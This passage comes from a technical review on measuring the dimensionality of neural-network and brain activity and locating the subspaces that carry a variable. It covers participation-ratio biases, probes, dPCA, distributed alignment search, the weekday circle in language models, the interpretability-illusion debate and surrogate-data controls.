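Gurnee and colleagues also removed the character-count subspace from one early layer, which had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. In another intervention, they replaced the average vector for the true character count with the average for a different count, only within the six dimensions, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line. These interventions show that the model uses the subspace, which the number of dimensions alone could not have shown. *Chasing the Counting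 Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the analysis on open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Too few inputs make the dimension look smaller

A participation ratio computed from a small sample of inputs is usually too low. Once each unit's mean has been subtracted, 100 inputs can fill at most 99 dimensions, and the estimate is affected well before it reaches that limit. Chun and colleagues show that, on average,

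1/measured ≈ 1/inputs + 1/units + 1/true.

The first term appears because the calculation compares each input with itself. If the activity is centred on zero and every activation vector has length 1, the reciprocal of the participation ratio is the average squared dot product over all pairs of inputs. For pairs of different inputs, this average is 1/true. But each input's dot product with itself is 1, however many dimensions the activity fills. With 100 inputs, these self-pairs are 1 in 100 of all pairs, so they add about 1/100 to the average. Pairing each unit with itself adds the second term in the same way.

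The table applies the formula to a layer with 4,096 units.

| Inputs | Measured if the true dimension is 50 | Measured if the true dimension is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 187 |

A researcher with 100 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs could therefore conclude that dogs take up 47 dimensions and cats only 33, when the true dimension is 50 for both. Using 100 photographs of each would remove this false difference but also shrink real ones. With 100 inputs, a fourfold difference in true dimension looks like a twofold one.

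The formula assumes that all three numbers are large, that the activation vectors have similar lengths, and that the units have similar overall activity. Chun and colleagues also derive a version for unequal lengths, which replaces the number of inputs with an effective number. If a quarter of the inputs caused nearly all the activity, 100 inputs would count as 25, and a true dimension of 50 would be measured as about 17. Two conditions with the same number of inputs can therefore have different biases.

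Their corrected estimator leaves out the self-pairs. The participation ratio is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both averages over combinations of inputs and units. The estimator computes these averages only from combinations in which all the inputs differ and all the units differ. This makes both averages unbiased, though dividing one by the other reintroduces a small bias. In simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the estimates stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

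Neuroscientists need both corrections because they record only some of the neurons in a brain area. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, so they only need to correct for the inputs. Chun and colleagues confirmed this with a Llama 3 model. They gave it 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded the 4,096 units of a layer at the last token of each sentence. Correcting for the inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both, while correcting for the units alone was no better than the ordinary formula.

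Nobody knows the true dimension of the Llama 3 activity, so the evidence for the estimator is that its estimate barely changes as sentences are added. This stability rules out a bias from having few sentences, but it doesn't show that these sentences are typical of everything the model can process.

### Noise and very large units

Noise can make the participation ratio too high. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, encountered this problem in small language models he had trained. He represented each token in a layer by its average activation vector over a limited number of contexts. This average still varies with the contexts used, and the variation is spread roughly equally over all directions, so it adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue.

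Even a small amount of noise can raise the participation ratio substantially when a layer has many units. Suppose a layer has 768 units, and its activity has a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and none in the rest. Its participation ratio is 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction raises the ratio to about 30.

Oskin also describes an opposite error. A finite sample tends to make the largest eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small, which lowers the ratio. The two errors may not cancel. The variation between contexts differed by a factor of 700 across his models, so noise alone could have made one model appear to have more dimensions than another.

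Oskin's remedy was to split the contexts into two halves, compute each token's average separately in each half, and calculate how the averages from one half vary with those from the other. Context noise in one half is unrelated to context noise in the other, so it cancels on average. The participation ratio changed by less than one for every model, which means noise had hardly affected the original numbers. The split removes only the upward error, although Oskin presents it as a remedy for both. Because both halves use the same tokens, any error from having a limited number of tokens remains.

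A few units with very large variance can distort the ratio much more. If 1,000 independent units each have a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 1,000. If one unit's standard deviation rises to 100, its variance becomes 10,000 and the ratio falls to 1.2, although the other 999 units are unchanged.

Some language models have units like this. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the participation ratio of the residual stream in three models, before and after dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation.

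| Model | Original activity | Standardised activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43 | 94 |

Qwen's original activity seems to occupy a single dimension. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low ratios in Qwen and Llama to one very large unit in each model, which holds 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama. Those shares are too small to explain the ratios by themselves. A ratio of 1.5 requires one direction to hold at least two-thirds of the variance, and a ratio of 1.0 requires almost all of it. Either other large units vary together with the largest one, or the shares and the ratios come from different samples.

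The standardised number is not necessarily more accurate, because standardising gives a unit that barely changes as much weight as one that changes a lot, even if later layers are sensitive only to the large changes. It also makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the activity leaves its covariance eigenvalues, and therefore its ordinary participation ratio, unchanged, but standardising after the rotation can give a different answer. This matters most in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't single out any axes. Reporting the participation ratio with and without standardising at least shows whether a low dimension is due to a few high-variance units.

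### How the dimension changes from layer to layer

Researchers often plot the dimension of each layer to see how a network transforms its inputs. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to convolutional networks trained to classify images. The intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers, then fell towards the output, and networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately.

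According to Chun and colleagues, earlier work found that the embedding dimension tends to fall from one processing stage to the next, both in convolutional image networks and in the visual cortex, and that this makes classes easier to separate with a linear boundary. This pattern is simpler than the one from TwoNN, but the two need not conflict. A layer can flatten a curved surface, which reduces the number of linear dimensions the surface fills without changing the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

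In language models, the dimension tends to peak in the middle layers. Chun and colleagues found this in Llama 3 with their corrected participation ratio, and they note that earlier studies had reported the same pattern, one of them using an entropy-based measure. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in intrinsic dimension in several language models. The layers at the peak were the first whose representations worked well for other language tasks.

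Sampling bias flattens a peak like this. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the formula predicts a measured dimension of 24 for a layer whose true dimension is 50, and 38 for one whose true dimension is 200. In the Llama 3 experiment, the ordinary participation ratio preserved the overall rise and fall at this sample size, but it was much too low and hid finer differences between layers. The shape of a profile is therefore more trustworthy than its height, if every layer is measured on the same inputs. Very large units could still change the shape if they appear in only some layers.

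### What the number leaves out

Humphries argues in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* that reasonable choices of analysis can make the same activity look low- or high-dimensional. His main example is a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, in which 128 components accounted for about 86% of the population's variance. The researchers who made the recording took this as evidence of high-dimensional activity. Humphries points out that 128 is only about 1% of the possible dimensions, so one could just as well call the activity low-dimensional.

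He then argues that 128 could be too low or too high. Each time step in the recording lasted half a second, which hides fast differences between neurons and so lowers the measured dimension. In his own data from 95 neurons of a sea slug, the dimension fell as he lengthened the time step. But the method was linear, so it measured the embedding dimension, and the intrinsic dimension could be much lower.

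A network that processes each image once has no time steps to consider, but other choices have similar effects. Reblitz-Richardson measured one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on 240 texts. The participation ratio was about 10 at the token just before the model's reply, 97 at the last token of the request, and 27 when the activity was averaged over the request. "The layer has ten dimensions" would be true of only the first of these measurements. The inputs matter too. Perich suggests that early neuroscience experiments found low dimensionality partly because the animals were doing simple, repetitive tasks. The same could happen with a language model tested on short sentences of one type.

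Even an accurate measurement of a layer's dimension does not identify the variables the layer represents. The three-unit layer has a participation ratio of 25/13, or about 1.9, and it would have the same ratio if the light and the animal exchanged directions, or if the layer encoded two different variables with the same variances. The dimension can still reveal that training has gone wrong. In the first five layers of Oskin's five successfully trained models, the average participation ratio was between 98 and 107. In three models whose training had gone badly, it was between 30 and 46, and in two of them a single layer had collapsed to about one or two dimensions. But we cannot tell from these numbers which information the failed models had lost.

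Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a later layer can apply large weights to a small signal and near-zero weights to a large one. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by transferring activity between paired requests, where one request in each pair violated a moral boundary. Transferring only the highest-variance direction reproduced about 3% of the full transfer's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on the model's moral judgement. Transferring three directions reproduced 27% and 46%. With only 42 pairs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the highest-variance direction clearly contributed little by itself.

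A familiar shape isn't a reliable sign of good performance either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied a language model whose representation of character count already fit a helix fairly well, with an R² of 0.69. Fine-tuning the model on line breaking raised R² only to 0.73, while fine-tuning it on the geometry raised it to 0.93. But the model trained on line breaking placed breaks more accurately, with an average error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 for the model trained on the geometry.

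Humphries distinguishes the weak principle that a few dimensions are a convenient way to describe the brain's activity from the strong principle that the brain computes with those dimensions. Finding a low dimension is compatible with both, so support for the strong principle has to come from other evidence. For example, in experiments where monkeys controlled a cursor with their neural activity, they learned new mappings from activity to movement faster when the mappings stayed within the existing low-dimensional space than when they required activity outside it.

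## How is the subspace that carries a variable found, and does the network use it?

A researcher has to find the subspace of a layer's activity that carries a variable, then change the activity inside that subspace to learn whether later layers use the variable.

### Finding a direction from labelled activity

Suppose a researcher can record only units 2 and 3 of the small layer that responds to cats and dogs.

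| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dim | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cat, bright | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Dog, dim | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog, bright | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The simplest method subtracts the average activation vector of one class from that of the other. The averages are (2, 3) for cats and (4, 3) for dogs, so the difference is (2, 0), which is unit 2 alone. This direction puts the two averages further apart than any other direction of the same length. The method doesn't account for the spread within each class, so it can't separate the bright cat from the dim dog, which both have the value 3.

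Training sets a linear probe's weights to minimise its prediction errors. Here the result is unit 2 minus unit 3, which separates the animals perfectly. Unit 3 gets a weight only because subtracting it cancels the effect of the light, so a unit with a large probe weight doesn't have to be selective for the variable.

The choice between these directions matters if the researcher then ablates one of them. Holding unit 2 at its mean removes all the information the two units carry about the animal. Removing the probe's direction sets both units to the average of their two values for each photograph, which is 1.5 and 3.5 for the cats and 2.5 and 4.5 for the dogs. The class averages still differ, and a new probe could classify three of the four photographs correctly.

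Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) finds both directions at once. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, developed its current form for brain recordings, in which many neurons respond to several variables. Ordinary PCA minimises

‖X − DᵀDX‖²,

where X is the activity with each unit's mean subtracted, D reduces it to a few numbers, and Dᵀ rebuilds it from them. PCA doesn't use the labels, and its first component often mixes variables. For units 2 and 3, it puts the photographs in the order dim cat, dim dog, bright cat, bright dog. dPCA minimises

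‖Xₛ − FDX‖²,

where Xₛ is the activity with each vector replaced by the average for its class. The method now has one set of directions for reading the variable (D) and another for rebuilding the averages (F). In the example, D is unit 2 minus unit 3 and F is unit 2 alone, and together they rebuild the averages exactly. These are the probe's direction and the difference of the means.

The full method splits the activity into a part for each variable and a part for their interactions, then fits a D and an F to each part. Because it rebuilds the class averages, it also roughly preserves the distances between classes. A method that only separates classes can space three classes equally even when two are nearly the same.

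### Learning the subspace from its effects

All three methods need only the activity and the labels, so none of them tests whether the network uses what they find. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a subspace by its effect on the output.

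Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesized algorithm with named intermediate variables. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces part of its activity with the corresponding activity from a source input. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. If the replaced part carries a certain variable, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when that variable takes its value from the source input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

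Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the output is "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others. The hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs separately. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the variable for the first input should change the output to "true". Swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false" and the hypothesis seems wrong.

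But the hidden layer has only rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activity back, swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the result is exactly the activity for (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". The hypothesis therefore holds for directions, even though it fails for single units.

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps in the chosen coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The researcher also has to decide how many dimensions each variable gets. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each size, keeps the best,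 and takes the final score from interventions not used in training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns the size along with the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. They found a rotation that gave each pair's equality its own subspace, with an accuracy of 100%. They also got 100% with a language model that determined whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. The variable in that case was whether one of the differing words entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

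In the language model, however, the subspace consisted of separate representations of the two words, which the network needed to work out the entailment, rather than a representation of the entailment itself. The equality subspaces could not be split in this way. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. A different algorithm could still get the same score.

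### The weekday circle

Researchers have followed one variable, the day of the week, from discovery to intervention. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for variables that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

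An SAE tends to represent a circle with many similar directions that point to different parts of it. Two directions could represent the whole circle, but both would be active for almost every point on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the SAE's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activity from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century in the same way. Mistral had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked how strongly the group was active.

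To avoid judging by eye alone, Engels and colleagues scored each group on whether it needed two dimensions. A two-dimensional feature doesn't need both if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable features.

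Seeing the circle requires two directions. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their values along the direction that points at Monday are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A slightly different direction would give all seven days different values, but not in the order of the week. With both coordinates, going forward two days is the same rotation, about 103 degrees, from any starting day.

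Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day or month and every interval up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

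GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so finding a circle isn't evidence that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activity at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced this activity to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day or month to its place on a circle. They then moved the activity to the place of a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to match the new day or month.

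In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost as large an effect as replacing the token's whole activation vector with one from a question about the new day. It usually had a larger effect than replacing all five components, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing the components left the rest of the activity in place, where it could still carry the original day. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question.

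A further test gives better evidence that the plane is a feature of the model and not an artifact of the probe. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle within the plane that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral before they set any questions. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, which is negative if the model has switched. The average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the ordinary probe's plane. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, but the probe's plane gave 0.03 and no longer worked.

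They also placed the activity at points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

A circle drawn through the positions of the seven days suggests that the points between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

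Moving the activity for "Wednesday" along the circle also barely changed the hour the model predicted after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity in layer 2 around the circle at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened in layer 28, near the output. In almost 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activity formed seven clusters with nothing between them. Swapping one day for another is still a valid test of the plane. But the plane seems to hold seven separate states, so a researcher shouldn't interpret a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as Monday night.

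### How much do two subspaces overlap?

Having found a subspace for weekdays and one for months, a researcher might ask whether they are the same. Neuroscientists asked this about the motor cortex, where the same neurons are active while a monkey prepares to reach and while it moves. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, measured the overlap with an alignment index:

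alignment index = (variance of preparatory activity within the top ten movement components) / (variance of preparatory activity within its own top ten components).

The denominator uses the ten directions that capture the most preparatory variance, so the index ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

The index can depend on which condition comes first. Suppose that in a layer of three units, condition A has variances of 4, 1 and 0 along the three axes, and condition B has variances of 0, 3 and 2. If we keep two components for each condition, B's components are the second and third axes. They capture 1 of A's total variance of 5, so the index is 0.2. In the other direction, A's components are the first and second axes, which capture 3 of B's total variance of 5, so the index is 0.6.

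In both monkeys that Elsayed and colleagues studied, the index was close to zero. The neurons didn't fall into separate preparatory and movement groups, so sorting them by when they were active would not have revealed the separation between the two subspaces. A linear decoder could still predict the movement activity from the preparatory activity (R² of 0.95 and 0.97), so the subspaces were linked.

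### Which random subspace is a fair comparison?

An index close to zero is surprising only if unrelated subspaces would usually overlap more. Completely random directions are a weak control for this in a large layer. If a layer has 4,096 units, the variances along any 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to the total. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so on average it carries 1/4,096 of the variance, or 0.024%. Ablating it will usually do almost nothing. If ablating the weekday plane does more, this may show only that the plane contains more activity.

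Comparing against random directions from the whole space can also reverse the result of an overlap test. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units but its activity is spread evenly over only 20 dimensions, and two conditions each use ten of them. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the whole space have an average overlap index of 10/4,096, or 0.002, so a measured index of 0.2 looks like strong overlap. But two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the 20 dimensions the layer uses have an average index of 10/20, or 0.5, so the two conditions overlap less than expected by chance.

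Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their random subspaces according to the data's covariance over the whole task. One way to do this is to draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activity, then make them perpendicular to each other. Directions with more activity are then sampled more often. The real index was lower than expected from 10,000 such subspaces (p < 0.001), so preparation and movement were more separate than the limited dimensionality of the activity would explain. Completely random subspaces would have an average index of only about 0.08 with 127 neurons, as in one monkey, so a value near zero would have seemed unremarkable.

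A direction drawn in this way carries, on average, a share of the variance roughly equal to 1 divided by the participation ratio. For a layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50, that is 2%, about 80 times the share of a completely random direction. Ablating such directions is therefore a much stricter control. This control works badly if one direction holds nearly all the variance, as in the original activity of Qwen2.5-7B, because almost every draw then points along that direction. For steering, researchers can match the size of the change directly, as Gupta and colleagues did when they compared movement along the weekday circle with equally large movements in other directions.

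### A swap can work by an unnatural route

Even if an intervention beats a fair control, it may work by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input. For the input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

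Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Unit 3 carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and a researcher swaps the activity along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines units 1 and 2. Along that direction the two inputs differ only because unit 1 is 4 higher for the source. The swap adds half of this difference to each unit, so the activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped unit 3. The swap took a difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and changed the output by activating unit 2, which is normally inactive.

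Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences that mention Mary and John and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should predict "Mary". The variable was whether the repeated name is the first or second name in the sentence. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass this information through the residual stream and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream. They then measured the percentage by which a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the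 correct name, with 100% meaning that no preference was left.

| Activity swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

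Swapping one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, but swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction, removed none. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, the same pattern as in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They accept the direction in the residual stream as a real representation of the variable.

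In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the term "illusion". They argue that real activity nearly always varies in some directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation can include such directions too.

Their main example applies the test to unit 3 of the small network, which both sides regard as the right answer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the part of a direction that lies along (0, 2, 1) can affect the output. For unit 3, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the effect, so the test would classify unit 3 as an illusion.

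The 20% depends on the length of the vector used in the swap. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If it is lengthened to 1, the swap produces an output of 5 and keeps the whole effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues did rescale in this way, and say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the illusion. Even so, the test can't distinguish unit 3 from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) here, with or without rescaling. The misleading direction also keeps its whole effect after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than unit 3.

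Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are artificial, because a rotation of the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that real models are different, since a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the results from GPT-2. They regard 4.2% of predictions changed as a failure to find anything, since DAS has reached about 85% in other work. They add that the measure of preference can mislead, because a drop in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each remove half of the preference would together change the prediction.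 In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores this variable. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, found an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of the information. The groups mostly disagree about what to call a direction that changes the output without carrying the variable in normal use. Swapping the whole component is a simple check that doesn't depend on the disputed calculation, and it would have immediately raised doubts about the MLP direction. The groups overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote the DAS paper, the reply, and the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

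The repeated search also found a population effect. DAS reached about 48% accuracy on the combined output of the attention heads in layer 8, but 0% on each head alone and below 20% on the two most important heads together.

### With a flexible enough map, almost any network passes

DAS normally looks for a rotation, so it can only find variables that lie in flat subspaces. A nonlinear map could also find variables that a network might store in more complicated ways, but the map has to be restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some invertible map matches the two perfectly. If any map is allowed, a perfect match is therefore not evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

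The main conditions are that, in every layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors and some activation vector leads to each possible output. A flexible map can then, in effect, recover the input from the activation vector and store the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can produce an activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the map has done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

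The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that the test can succeed even when the network can't. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the same kind of sentences about two people. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task, yet a non-linear map could match the algorithm to them. Such a map also scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage they tested, including before training.

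Flexible maps also removed differences between layers. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps scored almost perfectly on the two equalities in all three layers. Linear maps found them in the early layers but did much worse in the third, so a researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer uses these variables by then. One algorithm, which only copies the first object, stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, but Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small.

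Restricting the map to rotations makes the test much more informative, because a rotation can't compute new non-linear functions of the information it rearranges. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map scored close to perfect only after full training, and its score followed the model's accuracy fairly closely. However, it sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

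Testing on new data is a second safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had fitted those particular names rather than finding where the model stores the order of names in general. Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, or report how the score rises as the map becomes more complex. Earlier researchers checked probes in similar ways, for example with control tasks.

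Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They recommend a linear one if there is independent reason to think that the network stores the variable linearly. A linear map will miss variables stored in other ways, but it can capture some that seem non-linear. For example, they cite the work on weekday circles by Engels and colleagues as evidence of non-linear encoding, yet a rotation can isolate the whole circle because it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues ruled out a single direction, so the researcher needs two dimensions for this variable rather than a curved map.

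## Is the structure more than a by-product of how single units are tuned?

An intervention can show that a network uses a subspace, but not that studying single units would have missed it. If many units are tuned to the same variable, their joint activity will fill few dimensions and some weighted sum of them will track the variable. Both facts follow from what each unit responds to. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings: an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena?*, developed a test for this problem that compares the real activity with surrogate data that share its simple features but are otherwise random.

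### Two units that follow one stimulus

Elsayed and Cunningham begin with two simulated units that respond to the same stimulus. Because the units rise and fall together, their joint activity lies close to a line, and one weighted sum captures 99% of the variance. A researcher who looked only at the joint activity might report a one-dimensional population code.

The usual control is to independently shuffle each unit's responses between conditions. After shuffling, the best weighted sum captures only 61% of the variance, and the real result is significant at P < 0.001. This shows that the two units are related, but the researcher needed to rule out that the line follows from the units' tuning, and the test can't do that because shuffling also destroys the tuning. When surrogates keep the tuning, about a third of them look at least as one-dimensional as the real units (P = 0.34), so the population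 result is what we would expect from the tuning alone.

### What the surrogates hold fixed

Recordings of this kind form a block of numbers with three axes: time, unit and condition, where a condition might be a particular reaching movement. Elsayed and Cunningham summarise the block with three covariance matrices, one for each axis, each pooled over the other two axes.

- The covariance across times records how similar the activity is from one moment to another. Keeping it makes the surrogates as smooth as the real data.
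- The covariance across units records which units rise and fall together.
- The covariance across conditions records which conditions produce similar activity. This is how the method keeps tuning.

They offer two ways to make surrogates with these properties. One, corrected Fisher randomisation, starts with an ordinary shuffle. A weight matrix then transforms the shuffled data, with weights optimised to bring the three covariance matrices as close as possible to the real ones (Li, 2018, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*). Each new surrogate needs its own shuffle and optimisation.

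Tensor maximum entropy doesn't shuffle anything. It finds the most random probability distribution that has the right means and the right three covariance matrices on average, then draws surrogates from it. The solution is a normal distribution with a simple form. Each covariance matrix has its own principal components, so one can combine time pattern i, unit pattern j and condition pattern k. The strength of that combination varies at random with variance

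1 / (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ),

where the numbers a, b and c are chosen to reproduce the three matrices. Once a researcher has found these numbers, drawing another surrogate takes little work.

Neither method copies the tuning curves of individual units. A surrogate has the same overall similarities between conditions as the real data, but its third unit may prefer a different condition from the real third unit. The researcher can also leave out one or two of the matrices. Li considers this the method's larger contribution, because comparing combinations shows which kind of correlation a population result depends on.

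### Decisions in prefrontal cortex and rotations in motor cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the test to two published findings about monkeys. The first was that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of the stimulus and the animal's decision, although one weighted sum of neurons tracks the stimulus and another tracks the decision. The decision readout was better than the readouts from its surrogates, but the stimulus readout was not (P values from 0.28 to 0.72). The prefrontal neurons still carry information about the stimulus, and the stimulus readout works, but no better than expected from the data's smoothness, tuning and correlations.

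The second finding came from the motor cortex. In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the activity of the population rotates while a monkey reaches, even though reaching is not a rhythmic movement. They found the rotations with a method called jPCA. Michaels and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, set out its steps. The researcher reduces the activity to its first six principal components, x, and measures how x changes from each moment to the next. A regression then looks for a matrix M that predicts the change from the current state:

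dx/dt = Mx.

jPCA finds rotations by requiring M to be skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. The predicted change is then always at right angles to x, so the state circles the origin. The R² of the regression measures how much of the change this equation explains.

The motor cortex dynamics exceeded those of every kind of surrogate (P < 0.001). A small example shows how this could happen when the surrogates share all three covariance matrices with the data. Two units go through one full cycle in each of four conditions, and the table gives two possible data sets.

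| Condition | Set A: unit 1, unit 2 | Set B: unit 1, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sin t, cos t | sin t, cos t |
| 2 | cos t, −sin t | sin t, −cos t |
| 3 | −sin t, −cos t | −sin t, −cos t |
| 4 | −cos t, sin t | −sin t, cos t |

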